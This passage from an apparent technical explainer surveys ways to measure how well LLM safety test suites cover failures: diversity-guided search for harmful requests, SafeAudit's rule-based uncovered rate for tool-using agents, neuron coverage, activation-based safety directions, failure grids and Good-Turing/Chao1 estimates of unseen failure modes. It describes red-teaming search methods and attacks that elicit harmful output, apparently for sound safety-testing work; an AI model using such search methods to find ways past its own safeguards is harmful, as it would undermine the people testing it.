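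The most direct comparison comes from *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the STELLAR search for harmful requests. It reports more than a million tests on harmful requests, in-car navigation and car controls. The modified search kept an archive of earlier failures and favored new requests that were far from those failures in embedding distance. It also regularly replaced some requests that had caused no failure with random ones or ones far from the archive.

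The team then pooled the failures from all methods, clustered them, and counted how many clusters included failures from each method. Finding more failures would by itself raise that count, so they compared samples with equal numbers of failures. The last column shows the average number of failures in a two-hour run.

| How the tests were chosen | Clusters reached, all five systems | Clusters reached, harmful requests | Failures found, harmful requests to GPT-4o |
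|---|---|---|---|
| Search for failures only | 72% | 50% | 216 |
| Search for failures and distance, random replacements | 77% | 60% | 96 |
| Search for failures and distance, distant replacements | 78% | 58% | 114 |
| Covering four-way combinations | 73% | 61% | 79 |
| At random | 78% | 65% | 77 |

Rewarding distance made the search less narrow, but it did no better than random choice overall and somewhat worse on harmful requests. The scoring method should have favoured it, since the team also built the clusters from embeddings. In most settings, diversified search still finds more failures than random choice in the same time. The table compares equal-sized samples, which leaves out that advantage, so it doesn't show which method would find the most clusters in two hours.

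The search also discarded any request whose cosine similarity to another was above 0.8. That makes sense for requests for an Italian restaurant, but a similar filter could ruin a test suite for a personalised assistant. Adeola's near-copies had an average similarity of 0.992, so a filter at 0.8 would probably delete four of the five headache conversations. All the tests were single requests without user profiles or histories, so even this study doesn't settle the question for an assistant with memory.

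Embedding distance may also be the wrong thing to reward. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025) argue in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* that pursuing it does not necessarily produce tests from different risk categories. The hobby example shows how that can happen, but we would need to measure how often it does.

### Failures that models share

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) tests whether models that give different answers also make different mistakes. Tieman and Markou collected up to 50 answers from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts, and used embeddings to measure how much each pair of models' answers differed in meaning. They also measured how often the two models gave the same wrong answer on ten separate sets of benchmark questions, after allowing for chance.

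Semantic distance made almost no difference to the score for shared failure, which was 0.141 among the pairs closest in meaning and 0.139 among those furthest apart. A second measure, which compresses two models' answers together, did better. The less space this saves over compressing them separately, the fewer patterns the answers share. After a correction for how often each character occurs, the score for shared failure fell from 0.167 among the most similar pairs to 0.086 among the least similar. Less similar pairs still tended to have lower scores after the team controlled for semantic distance and the models' ability, with an average rank correlation of −0.22 (95% interval −0.31 to −0.12).

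This study compares models, not tests, so it is only indirect evidence about test suites. The two measures were also strongly correlated (rank correlation 0.79), so embeddings captured some of what mattered. Still, the study shows that a reasonable embedding score can miss the differences that go with different failures. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) provides a similar hint from programming. Changing the prompt had a negligible effect on the extent to which the resulting programs failed on the same inputs, while changing the model had the largest effect.

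### Checking the link on one's own data

A team can find out whether its own diversity score is related to failure modes. Suppose an assistant fails in 200 of the 2,000 conversations in the running example.

The team first sorts the failures into failure modes without using the embedding that supplies the diversity score, because clustering with that embedding would build part of the correlation into the result. For each failure, someone could record which fact the assistant missed and what harm might follow, and count failures that match on both as one mode. A second person should sort a sample separately.

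Next, the team draws several hundred smaller suites of equal size, say 100 conversations each. Purely random samples would all have about the same diversity, so the team should draw some suites from only five user profiles, some from ten or 25, and some from all 50. It calculates each suite's diversity score and counts its distinct failure modes, then calculates the rank correlation between the two across all suites. It should also test the number of profiles as a predictor. If that number predicts the count of failure modes as well as the embedding-based diversity score does, the score adds nothing.

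In *ProbeLLM* (2026), models with higher error rates also had more clusters of failures, with a correlation of 0.864. *ProbeLLM* takes this as a sign that such models fail in more varied ways, but some of the correlation may arise simply because a larger number of failures tends to include more kinds. If an assistant has 12 equally common failure modes, 12 failures will reveal about 7.8 of them on average, and 40 failures will reveal about 11.6. The correlation therefore needs a control for the number of failures.

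A partial rank correlation removes this effect:

*r* = (*r*_DM − *r*_DF × *r*_MF) ÷ √[(1 − *r*_DF²)(1 − *r*_MF²)],

where D is diversity, M is the number of failure modes and F is the number of failures. Suppose the correlation is 0.50 between diversity and modes, 0.55 between diversity and failures, and 0.80 between modes and failures. The partial correlation is then only 0.12, so nearly all of the apparent link comes from the more diverse suites having more failures. The team should report both figures, because finding more failures is useful too.

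The usual significance test would greatly understate the uncertainty, because the small suites share conversations and all come from the same 50 profiles. Tieman and Markou had a similar problem because each of their models appeared in many pairs, and they handled it by resampling whole models. Here the team would repeat the whole calculation perhaps 2,000 times, each time with 50 profiles drawn at random with replacement. The range containing the middle 95% of the results would give a fair idea of the uncertainty.

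The method needs many failures. A suite of 100 conversations contains about ten failures at a failure rate of 10%, but at 0.6% most such suites would contain none, so there would be nothing to correlate. A team with a very safe assistant could run the check on an older version that fails more often, although the correlation might differ between versions.

If the partial correlation is close to zero, the team can choose the risks and decisive facts from its scenario taxonomy and still use embedding distance to vary the subject and wording of the conversations that test each one.

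## Measuring coverage by safety rules, model internals and kinds of failure

A test suite's embedding distance can rise without the suite exposing any new kind of failure, so researchers have also tried to measure risk more directly. Some identify which safety rule would have prevented a failure. Others look at which parts of the model a test activates, or sort failures by cause.

### Counting failures by the rule that would prevent them

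In *Who Tests the Testers?*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) describe SafeAudit, a way to estimate how much an existing benchmark leaves out. They tested agents, which are language models that act through tools such as email, calendars and payment systems. In one example, a user asks an agent to forward a financial report to the billing head. The contact search returns two people, an employee and an outside contractor, and the agent sends the report to whichever is listed first.

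SafeAudit treats two failures as different if they need different fixes. In the hobby example, one rule, "check the user's stored medication before suggesting a painkiller", could prevent all 100 failures, so they count as one. This suits developers because each item on the resulting list corresponds to a fix.

SafeAudit applies the principle in four steps:

1. A language model reads each benchmark case and writes a rule that would prevent the failure, beginning with "MUST" or "MUST NOT".
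2. The team reduces these rules to a short list that still makes every benchmark case safe.
3. A generator writes new cases for the same agent and tools.
4. The team adds the first rule to the agent's instructions, runs the new cases and discards those that a judge now labels safe. It repeats this with each remaining rule.

The result is the uncovered rate:

uncovered rate = cases still unsafe after every rule ÷ all generated cases.

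The second step uses a method called greedy set cover, which repeatedly picks the rule that prevents the most remaining failures. Suppose rule A prevents six of a benchmark's ten failures, rule B prevents five and rule C prevents three. The method picks A first. If A already prevents four of B's five failures but none of C's, B would add only one and C would add three, so the method picks C next and B last. It is quick, though it doesn't always find the shortest list. A person then removes any rule that has the same meaning as another. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, Chen and colleagues ended up with between 7 and 20 rules per environment.

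They took four environments, such as email or online shopping, from each of three benchmarks: Agent-SafetyBench, AgentHarm and ToolSafety. For each environment, three methods wrote 500 cases apiece. SafeAudit's generator first listed 25 patterns, each a sequence of tool calls with a point where something could go wrong, and then wrote 20 requests per pattern with varied users and jobs. DirectGen simply asked a model for ways in which the agent could fail, and SIRAJ worked from a fixed list of risk categories. These are the average uncovered rates across the 12 environments:

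| Agent | DirectGen | SIRAJ | SafeAudit | SafeAudit, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 23% | 30% | 45% | 13% to 78% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 9% | 19% | 30% | 6% to 63% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8% | 17% | 19% | 10% to 35% |

SafeAudit had the highest rate in 31 of the 36 combinations of environment and agent. The biggest exception was ToolSafety's environment of small web utilities, where 50.0% of SIRAJ's cases and 34.6% of SafeAudit's stayed unsafe with Llama 3.1 8B. Chen and colleagues conclude that the benchmarks leave more than 20% of unsafe patterns uncovered, but 17 of SafeAudit's 36 rates were below 20%.

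Stronger agents had much lower uncovered rates. In five Agent-SafetyBench environments, the rate was between 6.6% and 13.4% for GPT-5 and between 37.8% and 69.6% for GPT-4o-mini.

### What else changes the uncovered rate

On the same benchmark, the average uncovered rate for those five environments was 9% with GPT-5 and 56% with GPT-4o-mini, so the rate depends on the agent as well as the benchmark. A benchmark looks less complete when the agent ignores its instructions than when it applies each rule sensibly to new situations.

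Incompetence can also lower the rate. Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest average in the table, but it was also the worst at harmless tasks. It completed 56% to 72% of them, depending on the environment, compared with 84% to 92% for GPT-4o-mini. Some of its apparent safety may come from failing at tasks before it can do damage.

Chance matters too, because one safe run is enough to discard a case. Suppose that an agent acts unsafely in 90% of runs and that none of the rules has any effect on it. After 12 useless rules, only

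0.9^12 ≈ 28%

of the cases would have been unsafe every time. A benchmark with more rules would therefore look more complete even if the extra rules did nothing.

Chen and colleagues repeated the test with the rules in random orders, and the uncovered rate varied with a standard deviation of 5 to 9 points. Their main text describes adding the rules one after another, but their published algorithm tries each rule by itself. If they did try each rule by itself, the order can't affect which cases no rule covers, and the variation must come from randomness in the agent or the judge.

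The wording of the rules determines what counts as a new failure. If a rule only forbids suggesting ibuprofen to people on blood thinners, the same mistake with aspirin would look like a gap in the benchmark. A rule against discussing medication at all would make almost everything safe, and the benchmark would look complete. Chen and colleagues found that vague rules such as "MUST verify all data" didn't work, and they checked that their rules did not make agents refuse ordinary tasks. Success on harmless tasks fell by about 5 percentage points on average, but each environment had only 25 tasks, so a single task accounts for 4 points.

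The judge affects the size of SafeAudit's lead. The main results used a small model trained to judge replies, with an accuracy of 91.5%. When GPT-4.1 judged the replies instead, SafeAudit still beat the baseline in all four environments where the team compared the judges, but its lead shrank from 25 points to 12 in email and from 31 to 14 in a home-assistant environment. The comparison also favours SafeAudit because its generator was instructed to discard any pattern that a simple rule could easily block, while DirectGen was not.

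The denominator is the number of cases a generator happened to write, not the number of ways an agent can be unsafe. Chen and colleagues accept that there is no limit to the ways an agent can be unsafe, and they treat the rate as a relative signal. The rate rose and then levelled off as they increased the number of cases from 10 to 100. The denominator also includes cases that the agent would have handled safely without any rules.

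The running example, in which an assistant fails in 200 of 2,000 conversations, shows how much that matters. Suppose the team turns the 200 failures into a short list of rules and then collects 500 new conversations from another source. Without the rules, the assistant fails in 60 of them. With all the rules in its instructions, it still fails in 15. SafeAudit's formula gives an uncovered rate of 15 ÷ 500 = 3%. The share of new failures that the rules did not prevent is 15 ÷ 60 = 25%, which is more informative about the original suite. The team should run each of the 60 conversations several times, with and without the rules, to avoid crediting the rules for a reply that was safe by chance.

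Trying each of 200 candidate rules on each of 200 failures would take 40,000 runs, so the team would probably want to group obvious duplicates first.

### Neuron coverage

Other measures use data from inside the model. A neural network consists of many simple units called neurons, each of which produces a number, its activation, for every input. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold for at least one test. It is adapted from code coverage, on the theory that a neuron no test has activated is like a line of code no test has run.

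The threshold has a large effect on neuron coverage. When Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) ran 5,000 texts through Llama 2 in *Antidote or Placebo?*, coverage was 97% at a threshold of 0.25, 60% at 0.5 and 37% at 0.75. A smaller model, BERT, reached 100% at the lowest threshold, so no further test could have raised its score.

One finer version of the measure divides each neuron's range of values into intervals and counts how many the tests reach. Another records which neurons in a layer are the most active. A language model writes its reply one piece at a time, so *LeCov* (2024) also counts how often a neuron is strongly active during the reply.

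Early results for language models were encouraging. In *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) added 500 inputs of various kinds to a set of 1,500 ordinary questions and measured the change in neuron coverage in four open models. Paraphrases of the original questions raised coverage by an average of 3% in the models' attention layers, which relate the words of a text to one another. Attacks designed to make the model produce harmful content raised it by 15%. But the largest rise, 24%, was in Pythia-12B, which has no safety training, so the increases may partly reflect the unusual form of the attacks.

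Ren and colleagues separated novelty from error more carefully. They made small changes, such as adding a letter to a word, to texts that a model had handled correctly. Some changes caused an error and others left the answer unchanged. Adding the error-causing versions to the test set raised coverage by only 0.32% more than adding the others, so nearly all of the increase came from the texts being new.

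Neuron coverage did better as a measure of variety. Ren and colleagues compared sets of varied texts with sets made by lightly altering a few texts many times, and coverage ranked the sets correctly in about 80% of comparisons. It also ranked sets with a better balance of categories higher in 30 of 33 comparisons. But embeddings can also measure variety, and they don't need access to the model under test.

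Using coverage to guide a search helped somewhat in finding errors. Of 10,000 texts produced by random changes, 15.9% caused an error. Keeping the changes that raised any of three neuron coverage measures increased this to 20.5%, while using a single measure gave between 16.0% and 18.2%. The study tested models with at most 7 billion parameters on ordinary tasks, such as sorting news articles and translating, so it is indirect evidence about the safety of a modern assistant.

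### Safety directions inside the model

*RACC* tries to ignore most of what neurons do and keep only the part related to safety. Three principles guide its design:

- Paraphrases of a test that is already in the suite should add little to the score.
- Harmless prompts should also add little.
- Attacks that succeed should add a lot.

The method begins with about 100 harmful prompts spread evenly over the categories that the tester wants to cover. It runs them through the model and records the activations in several middle layers. It then applies principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most, and keeps 64 of them. The activation of direction *j* for a new prompt *x* is

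*f*ⱼ(*x*) = *v*ⱼ · (*h*(*x*) − *μ*),

where *h*(*x*) is the list of activations that the prompt produces, *μ* is the average for the 100 harmful prompts and *v*ⱼ is the direction.

The method counts the directions a suite activates and the pairs of directions that one prompt activates together, much as a covering array counts pairs of attribute values. 64 directions form 2,016 pairs. Other scores record how strongly the prompts activate each direction, which clusters of harmful prompts they fall into and whether any lie in the gaps between clusters.

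*RACC* tests the three principles by adding different kinds of material to a set of harmful prompts. The table shows the average change in the six new scores and five older neuron measures, for three open models and two collections of harmful prompts.

| Material added | New scores, SorryBench | Neuron measures, SorryBench | New scores, ORBench | Neuron measures, ORBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More harmful prompts | +5.8% | +8.8% | +11.0% | +7.9% |
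| Paraphrases | +1.7% | +7.8% | +6.7% | +21.7% |
| Harmless prompts | +0.8% | +21.6% | +2.7% | +43.3% |
| Successful attacks | +7.7% | +9.6% | +17.9% | +12.9% |

The difference was clearest with the harmless prompts, which barely moved the new scores but raised the neuron measures, on average, more than anything else did. Plain neuron coverage was already at 99% or more and hardly changed, but some of the other four neuron measures rose by over 80% on ORBench. The new scores also did not fully meet their own first principle on ORBench, because paraphrases raised them more than half as much as new harmful prompts did.

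In a more practical test, the team used the scores to pick prompts from a pool in which half were paraphrases or harmless. On SorryBench, when half of the pool had been chosen, 70% of the prompts picked using the combined new score were useful, compared with 25% for the neuron measures and the 50% expected from random choice. With the number of prompts fixed at 100, the new scores were also 52% higher for prompts from ten harm categories than for prompts from two.

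The scores depend on the harms in the initial set of prompts. When the tested harms came from entirely different categories, the combined score fell by 25%. The designers intended this, but it means that the method, like a scenario taxonomy, gives little credit for testing a harm that nobody thought to include.

The directions also describe how harmful prompts differ from one another, which is not necessarily how they differ from harmless ones. In one model, they roughly matched subjects such as deception, harassment, weapons and self-harm, so an innocent question about one of those subjects could also activate them. In one experiment, the prompt that added the most pairs was a harmless question about protecting user data. It activated 24 directions and so covered 276 of the 2,016 pairs (14%).

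The principle about harmless prompts could even be a drawback for a personalised assistant. The question in the headache example looks harmless without the user's history, so a method set up with openly harmful requests would probably count it as adding little coverage. A team could start instead with conversations in which the assistant failed a particular user, but it is unclear whether the resulting directions would detect a single decisive fact in a long history.

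All of these measures require the model's activations, which outside testers can't obtain for closed models such as those behind ChatGPT. *RACC* used open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. A tester could measure an open model's activations instead, but the closed model may represent the same conversation differently. Storage can also be a problem. Zhou and colleagues needed 5.2 terabytes for the activations from 8,000 queries. At that rate, the 2,000 conversations in the running example would take up 1.3 terabytes, and long histories could need far more. Keeping only 64 numbers per layer for each test avoids most of this storage.

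Two related methods change what the tester counts. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026) directs the model's attention to one written requirement in a prompt at a time, and counts the requirement as covered if the model then assigns the test a higher probability. *Less is Enough* (2026), a paper on creating varied training data, counts features found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many separate features. The paper describes this count as exact, unlike a count of clusters. It is exact for those features by definition, but that doesn't show whether the features are related to failures.

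### Grids of harm and mechanism

A grid sorts cases by how things went wrong as well as by what harm resulted. Chen and colleagues describe each case with three labels:

- The mechanism is one of five: ambiguity, stale information, missing information, using the wrong item from the right source, or trusting something unchecked.
- The position is the stage at which the fault occurs: retrieving information, matching it to a tool's inputs, acting, or checking the result.
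- The scenario is a short free label for what separates the right action from the wrong one, such as a person's role or the legal jurisdiction.

The misdirected financial report would probably be classified as ambiguity, acting and role. Someone could argue that the fault occurred earlier, when the search returned two people, so a tester needs written rules for such cases.

The five mechanisms and four positions make 20 cells. Chen and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to label every benchmark case and every new case that the rules had failed to stop. A new case counted as novel if its cell was empty in the benchmark, or if a model judged its scenario different from all those already in the cell. SafeAudit had the highest share of novel cases in nine of the 12 environments. In ToolSafety, the share was only about 40% to 55% for all three methods. So roughly half of the new cases that ToolSafety's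 rules failed to stop were of a kind already in the benchmark, but all of them count as gaps in the uncovered rate.

A grid for a personalised assistant could record which fact in the profile or history led to a failure, by what route, and what harm could follow. The routes below are suggestions and would need testing in practice.

| Route | Invented example | Where to look for a repair |
|---|---|---|
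| Not retrieved | Memory doesn't supply the note about blood thinners | Memory search |
| Ignored | The assistant has the note but suggests ibuprofen | Model or its instructions |
| Out of date | The assistant relies on a note that the user has stopped the drug, though they have started again | Memory updates |
| Misapplied | The assistant applies the user's medication to a question about a child | Model or the format of stored notes |
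| Given too much weight | After months of talk about money trouble, the assistant helps with a fraudulent loan application | Model's safety training |

A fact can matter to a failure even if it didn't change the assistant's reply. An assistant that ignores a note about a blood thinner gives the same reply it would have given without the note, when it should have given a different one. In other failures the fact changes the reply when it shouldn't, such as when a history of money trouble weakens a refusal. A tester can tell the two kinds apart by repeating the conversation several times with the fact removed.

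Finding the route takes more work. A developer can check the logs to see what the assistant retrieved from memory. An outside tester could add the fact from the note to the user's question. If the assistant then answers safely, it probably never retrieved the note, but if it still suggests ibuprofen, it is probably failing to use the fact.

With the ten attributes, six history features and eight kinds of harm in the running example, this grid would have 16 × 5 × 8 = 640 cells. The 200 failures could fill at most 200 of them. An empty cell might mean that the assistant handles the situation well, that nobody tested it or that the combination makes no sense. The team should therefore record both how many tests it aimed at each cell and how many failures it found there. It could also merge the facts into broader groups such as health, mood and money, though this would hide differences within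 a group.

### How the measures compare

| Measure | Access needed | Main cost | What counts as new | Main way to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety rules (SafeAudit) | Ability to change the assistant's instructions | Running each case again for each rule | A case that stays unsafe under the existing rules | An assistant that ignores rules makes the suite look incomplete |
| Neuron coverage | Model activations | Storing and processing very large numbers of activations | A neuron, or a pattern of neurons, not yet active | Harmless variety raises the score |
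| Safety directions (*RACC*) | Model activations and about 100 harmful prompts | One pass through the model per test | A direction or combination not yet active | Harms missing from the initial prompts earn little credit |
| Grid of fact, route and harm | Conversations, and ideally memory logs | Labelling each case, with a second person checking a sample | A case in an empty cell | Broad or vague categories fill up quickly |

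A team without access to activations can still use the rules and the grid, and check them against each other. When a failure still occurs with every rule in place, the team can look at its cell in the grid. If the suite has already found failures in that cell, the assistant may be ignoring a rule that covers this one. If the cell has no earlier tests, the suite has probably missed something.

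## Counting distinct failures and estimating how many remain

How often each known failure mode has turned up gives some indication of how many remain undiscovered, which a list of rules, attributes or harms cannot show. If every known failure mode has turned up many times, testers have probably found most of them, but if most have turned up only once, testers have probably missed others by chance. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate how many species live in a forest from the animals they trap.

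Suppose that the 2,000 conversations in the running example contain 60 failures, which the team sorts into 14 failure modes. Six modes turned up once and three turned up twice. The other five turned up 3, 5, 8, 12 and 20 times. (All these figures are invented.)

### Deciding which failures are the same

A team can group failures that share a cause, failures that the same fix would prevent, or failures with similar text. Each rule groups these four invented failures differently:

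| Failure | Cause | Fix | Text cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests ibuprofen to a user on a blood thinner, because memory search missed the note | Note not retrieved | Ask about medicines and illnesses before naming a painkiller | Ibuprofen |
| Suggests aspirin to a user on a blood thinner, despite having the note | Note ignored | Ask about medicines and illnesses before naming a painkiller | Aspirin |
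| Suggests ibuprofen to a user with kidney disease, despite having the note | Note ignored | Ask about medicines and illnesses before naming a painkiller | Ibuprofen |
| Recommends grapefruit juice to a user whose cholesterol drug reacts with it, because memory search missed the note | Note not retrieved | Repair memory search | Diet |

Cause and fix both give two failure modes, but not the same two, and text clustering gives three.

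Grouping by cause tells developers which component to repair, but someone has to work out what went wrong in each conversation. To group by fix, as SafeAudit does, the team applies one fix, reruns the failures several times and counts those that disappear as one mode. Fixes can overlap (repairing memory search would also prevent the first failure in the table), so the team should try them in a set order and assign each failure to the first fix that works. Clustering takes the least work, but embeddings can miss a single decisive fact.

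Whatever rule is used to group failures, two people can sort the same failures separately and then check, for each pair, whether they agree that the two failures show the same problem. Sixty failures form 1,770 pairs. Most pairs will obviously show different problems, so overall agreement will look high even if the two people rarely agree on which failures belong together. It is more useful to measure agreement only on the pairs that at least one of them put in the same group.

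Failure modes seen only once need a second reading because they have the most influence on the estimates below. They are also likely to include a judge's mistakes, since a false alarm often resembles no other failure. If two of the six modes seen only once were false alarms, the estimated number of unseen modes would fall from six to fewer than three.

### Drawing the discovery curve

If a team draws its discovery curve, the running count of distinct failure modes, in the order in which the tests ran, the shape depends partly on luck, because two rare modes may happen to appear on the first morning. To remove this effect, the team can shuffle the conversations, draw the curve again, repeat this 100 times or more and average the results. The average also has an exact formula:

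expected modes after *m* conversations = Σ [1 − C(*n* − *x*ᵢ, *m*) ÷ C(*n*, *m*)],

where *n* is the total number of conversations, *x*ᵢ is the number that showed mode *i*, and C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the chance that a random set of *m* conversations misses mode *i* altogether. The running example gives:

| Conversations | Expected number of modes found |
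|---|---|
| 500 | 7.0 |
| 1,000 | 10.1 |
| 1,500 | 12.3 |
| 2,000 | 14 |

The curve is flattening, but the last 500 conversations still added nearly two modes.

The averaged curve hides changes that happened during testing. If the developer updated the assistant after 1,000 conversations, new failure modes might appear in a burst, but shuffling would spread them evenly. The team should therefore also keep the curve in its original order. When each user has 40 conversations, the team should shuffle the order of users and keep each user's conversations together, because one user's conversations tend to fail in similar ways.

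The time since the last new discovery is a poor substitute for the curve. In a week-long automated test of an image-processing library, described in *STADS* (Böhme, 2018), the program had last done something new 18 minutes before the 12-hour mark. At 24 hours, the gap was only 31 seconds, even though new behaviour had become about nine times rarer.

### Borrowing from ecology

The standard method for estimating what a sample has missed comes from wartime codebreaking. German naval operators chose three-letter groups from a book as part of the key for the Enigma cipher machine, and Alan Turing wanted to know how likely the next message was to use a group the codebreakers had not yet seen. His colleague I. J. Good published the method in 1953. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025), Turing had a simple justification for it, but Good later forgot the details.

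Ecologists developed the idea further, and Böhme brought their methods to software testing. He mainly studies fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to other software. Each input corresponds to an animal an ecologist has caught. Its species is whatever the tester wants to count, such as the path the input takes through the code or the place where it causes a crash. Böhme hypothesizes that species seen only once or twice contain almost all the available information about those not yet seen. Common species add little because any sample would include them.

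Böhme's framework can be applied to a personalised assistant by treating each failure mode as a species and each failure as one animal. The framework requires that the same input always belongs to the same species, but a non-deterministic chatbot can produce different results from the same input. Böhme suggests treating the software's random choices as part of the input, so a second run of the same conversation counts as another sample.

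### The chance that the next failure is new

Imagine removing one of the 60 failures at random. It belongs to a mode that appears nowhere among the other 59 only if it is one of the six single failures, so the chance of that is 6 in 60. If all the failures are random draws from the same source, the removed failure is no different from the next one that the team will see. The *Good-Turing estimate* of the chance that the next failure shows a new mode is therefore

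*f*₁ ÷ *n* = 6 ÷ 60 = 10%,

where *f*₁ is the number of modes seen exactly once and *n* is the number of failures.

The same reasoning applies to conversations. Removing one of the 2,000 conversations at random loses a failure mode only if that conversation contained one of the six modes seen only once. The chance that the next conversation shows a new mode, called the discovery probability, is therefore 6 ÷ 2,000 = 0.3%, or about 1 in 333. This probability is also the slope at the right-hand end of the averaged discovery curve.

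The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* checks the estimate with simulated Enigma messages. In the first 2,000 messages, 802 letter groups appeared exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next message would use a new group was 802 ÷ 2,000 = 40.1%. Of the next 1,000 messages, 41.2% used a group that had not appeared before.

Sixty failures give a much less precise estimate. Böhme cites a proof that the estimate's mean squared error is below 1 ÷ *n*, so the typical error for 60 failures is less than 13 percentage points. The true figure could easily be 2% or 20%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a stricter guarantee, which limits the error in at least 95% of samples. For 2,000 conversations, that limit is about 11 percentage points, so the guarantee cannot rule out a discovery probability of 11%. The real error is probably far smaller, because the guarantee has to hold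 for every possible distribution of failures.

Better formulas exist, but the improvement is modest. Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, used an automated search to find a formula suited to each sample. The resulting formulas had a mean squared error about 80% of the Good-Turing estimate's.

### How many failure modes remain

The discovery probability measures how often unseen modes would appear, not how many there are. A 10% chance that the next failure is new could come from one fairly common mode that the suite happened to miss or from 100 extremely rare ones. The *Chao1* formula, named after the statistician Anne Chao, gives a minimum:

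estimated total = *S* + *f*₁² ÷ (2*f*₂),

where *S* is the number of modes found and *f*₂ is the number seen exactly twice. (The full version multiplies the last term by (*n* − 1) ÷ *n*, which makes little difference here.) The running example gives

14 + 6² ÷ (2 × 3) = 20.

To see where the formula comes from, suppose there are *N* rare modes, all equally likely, and each turns up *λ* times on average. By the usual formula for rare events, the Poisson distribution, the expected numbers seen zero, one and two times are

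- *f*₀ = *N*e^−*λ*
- *f*₁ = *Nλ*e^−*λ*
- *f*₂ = *Nλ*²e^−*λ* ÷ 2.

Dividing *f*₁² by 2*f*₂ gives *N*e^−*λ*, which is *f*₀, the number of modes not yet seen. In the example, *λ* = 2*f*₂ ÷ *f*₁ = 1, so each rare mode should turn up once on average, and the suite would miss about 37% of them by chance.

Real failure modes are not equally rare. Chao1 gives a lower bound on their total number because some may be so rare that they almost never appear, and so hardly affect *f*₁ or *f*₂. *The Rest is Silence* (2025), which applies the method to music, notes that the estimated share already found is therefore an upper bound. In the example, the team has found at most about 70% of the failure modes (14 of 20), apart from sampling error.

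That error is large because the estimate depends on a few failures. If one of the six modes seen once had turned up a second time, the estimate would be 14 + 25 ÷ 8, or about 17. If one of the three modes seen twice had turned up only once, the estimate would be 14 + 49 ÷ 4, or about 26.

When no mode turns up exactly twice, the formula would divide by zero, so the last term becomes *f*₁(*f*₁ − 1) ÷ 2. Assistant B in the first section, which fails 12 times in 12 different ways, has an estimated 12 + 66 = 78 failure modes. Assistant A, whose 400 failures all belong to one mode, has an estimated total of one.

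### Several conversations with the same user

The calculation so far treats the 60 failures as independent, but the 2,000 conversations involve only 50 users. If the assistant ignores one user's kidney disease, it may do so in five of that user's 40 conversations. This failure mode then looks fairly common, although the team has found only one user who triggers it.

The *Chao2* formula corrects for this by counting how many user profiles each mode occurs with. The arithmetic is the same, but the two counts become *Q*₁, the number of modes that occur with exactly one profile, and *Q*₂, the number that occur with exactly two. Ecologists use Chao2 when they record which species each trap contains but not how many animals, and each user profile here corresponds to a trap.

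| Modes that occur in | Counting failures | Counting profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one | 6 | 8 |
| Exactly two | 3 | 2 |
| More than two | 5 | 4 |
| Estimated total | 14 + 36 ÷ 6 = 20 | 14 + 64 ÷ 4 = 30 |

The estimate rises because two modes recurred only with a single user each. They now count as modes found in a single profile, which raises the numerator from 36 to 64. The number of modes that occur exactly twice also drops from three to two, so the denominator falls from 6 to 4. If failures had nothing to do with the user, the two counts would usually be similar. A large gap between them suggests that the team needs more users rather than more conversations with each one.

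Counting profiles also changes the discovery rate. By the same reasoning as before, the next user's 40 conversations should reveal an average of 8 ÷ 50 = 0.16 new modes, or about one new mode for every six new users. At the earlier rate of 0.3% per conversation, 40 conversations would reveal an average of 0.12 new modes.

With so few failures, the version of the formula matters too. A common correction for small samples changes the last term to *Q*₁(*Q*₁ − 1) ÷ [2(*Q*₂ + 1)]. This lowers the estimate from 30 to about 23, and the corresponding correction to Chao1 lowers its estimate from 20 to about 18. A team should choose the version before it sees the results.

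Chao2 can also handle conversations that show more than one problem, such as dangerous advice about a drug and encouragement to hide the drug from a doctor. The team would count the conversations that contain each failure mode. If each user profile has several conversations, however, the team should still count the profiles in which each mode appears, rather than the conversations.

### How labels change the estimate

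Suppose a second person sorts the same 60 failures and merges the six modes seen only once into two modes of three failures each. The total falls from 14 modes to 10, none of them seen only once, so the Good-Turing and Chao1 estimates of unseen modes both become zero. A third person might instead split each of the three modes seen twice into two, giving 17 modes, with 12 seen once and none seen twice.

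| How the same 60 failures are sorted | Modes found | Chance that the next failure is new | Chao1 total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six single failures merged into two modes | 10 | 0% | 10 |
| Original labels | 14 | 10% | 20 |
| Three modes seen twice split into six | 17 | 20% | 83 |

The assistant and the failures are the same in every row. A team may report "no unseen failure modes" only because it used broad labels.

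Two studies of language models show this effect in real data, though neither concerns safety failures. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) estimated how many useful instructions a prompt could contain for a given task. They collected 180 short instructions for each of five benchmarks and grouped them by how many words they shared. When two instructions had to share at least half of their combined vocabulary to match, nearly every instruction counted as its own type, and the total number of types seemed unlimited. When the threshold was a quarter, the estimated totals were finite, from about 191 types for one benchmark to about 550 for another. They conclude that whether the number of types levels off depends on how finely one divides them, not on the task.

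Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, used a method called KnowSum to estimate how many mathematical theorems a model knows. They asked each model 30,000 times to list 20 theorems, discarded names they could not find in reference sources, merged different names for the same theorem and counted how often each theorem appeared. From these counts, they estimated how many theorems had not yet appeared, using a smoothed form of the Good-Turing method. When they counted only items with "theorem" in the name, GPT-4o had listed 702 of an estimated 1,189. When they also accepted lemmas, laws, formulas and similar items, it had listed 974 of an estimated 2,410.

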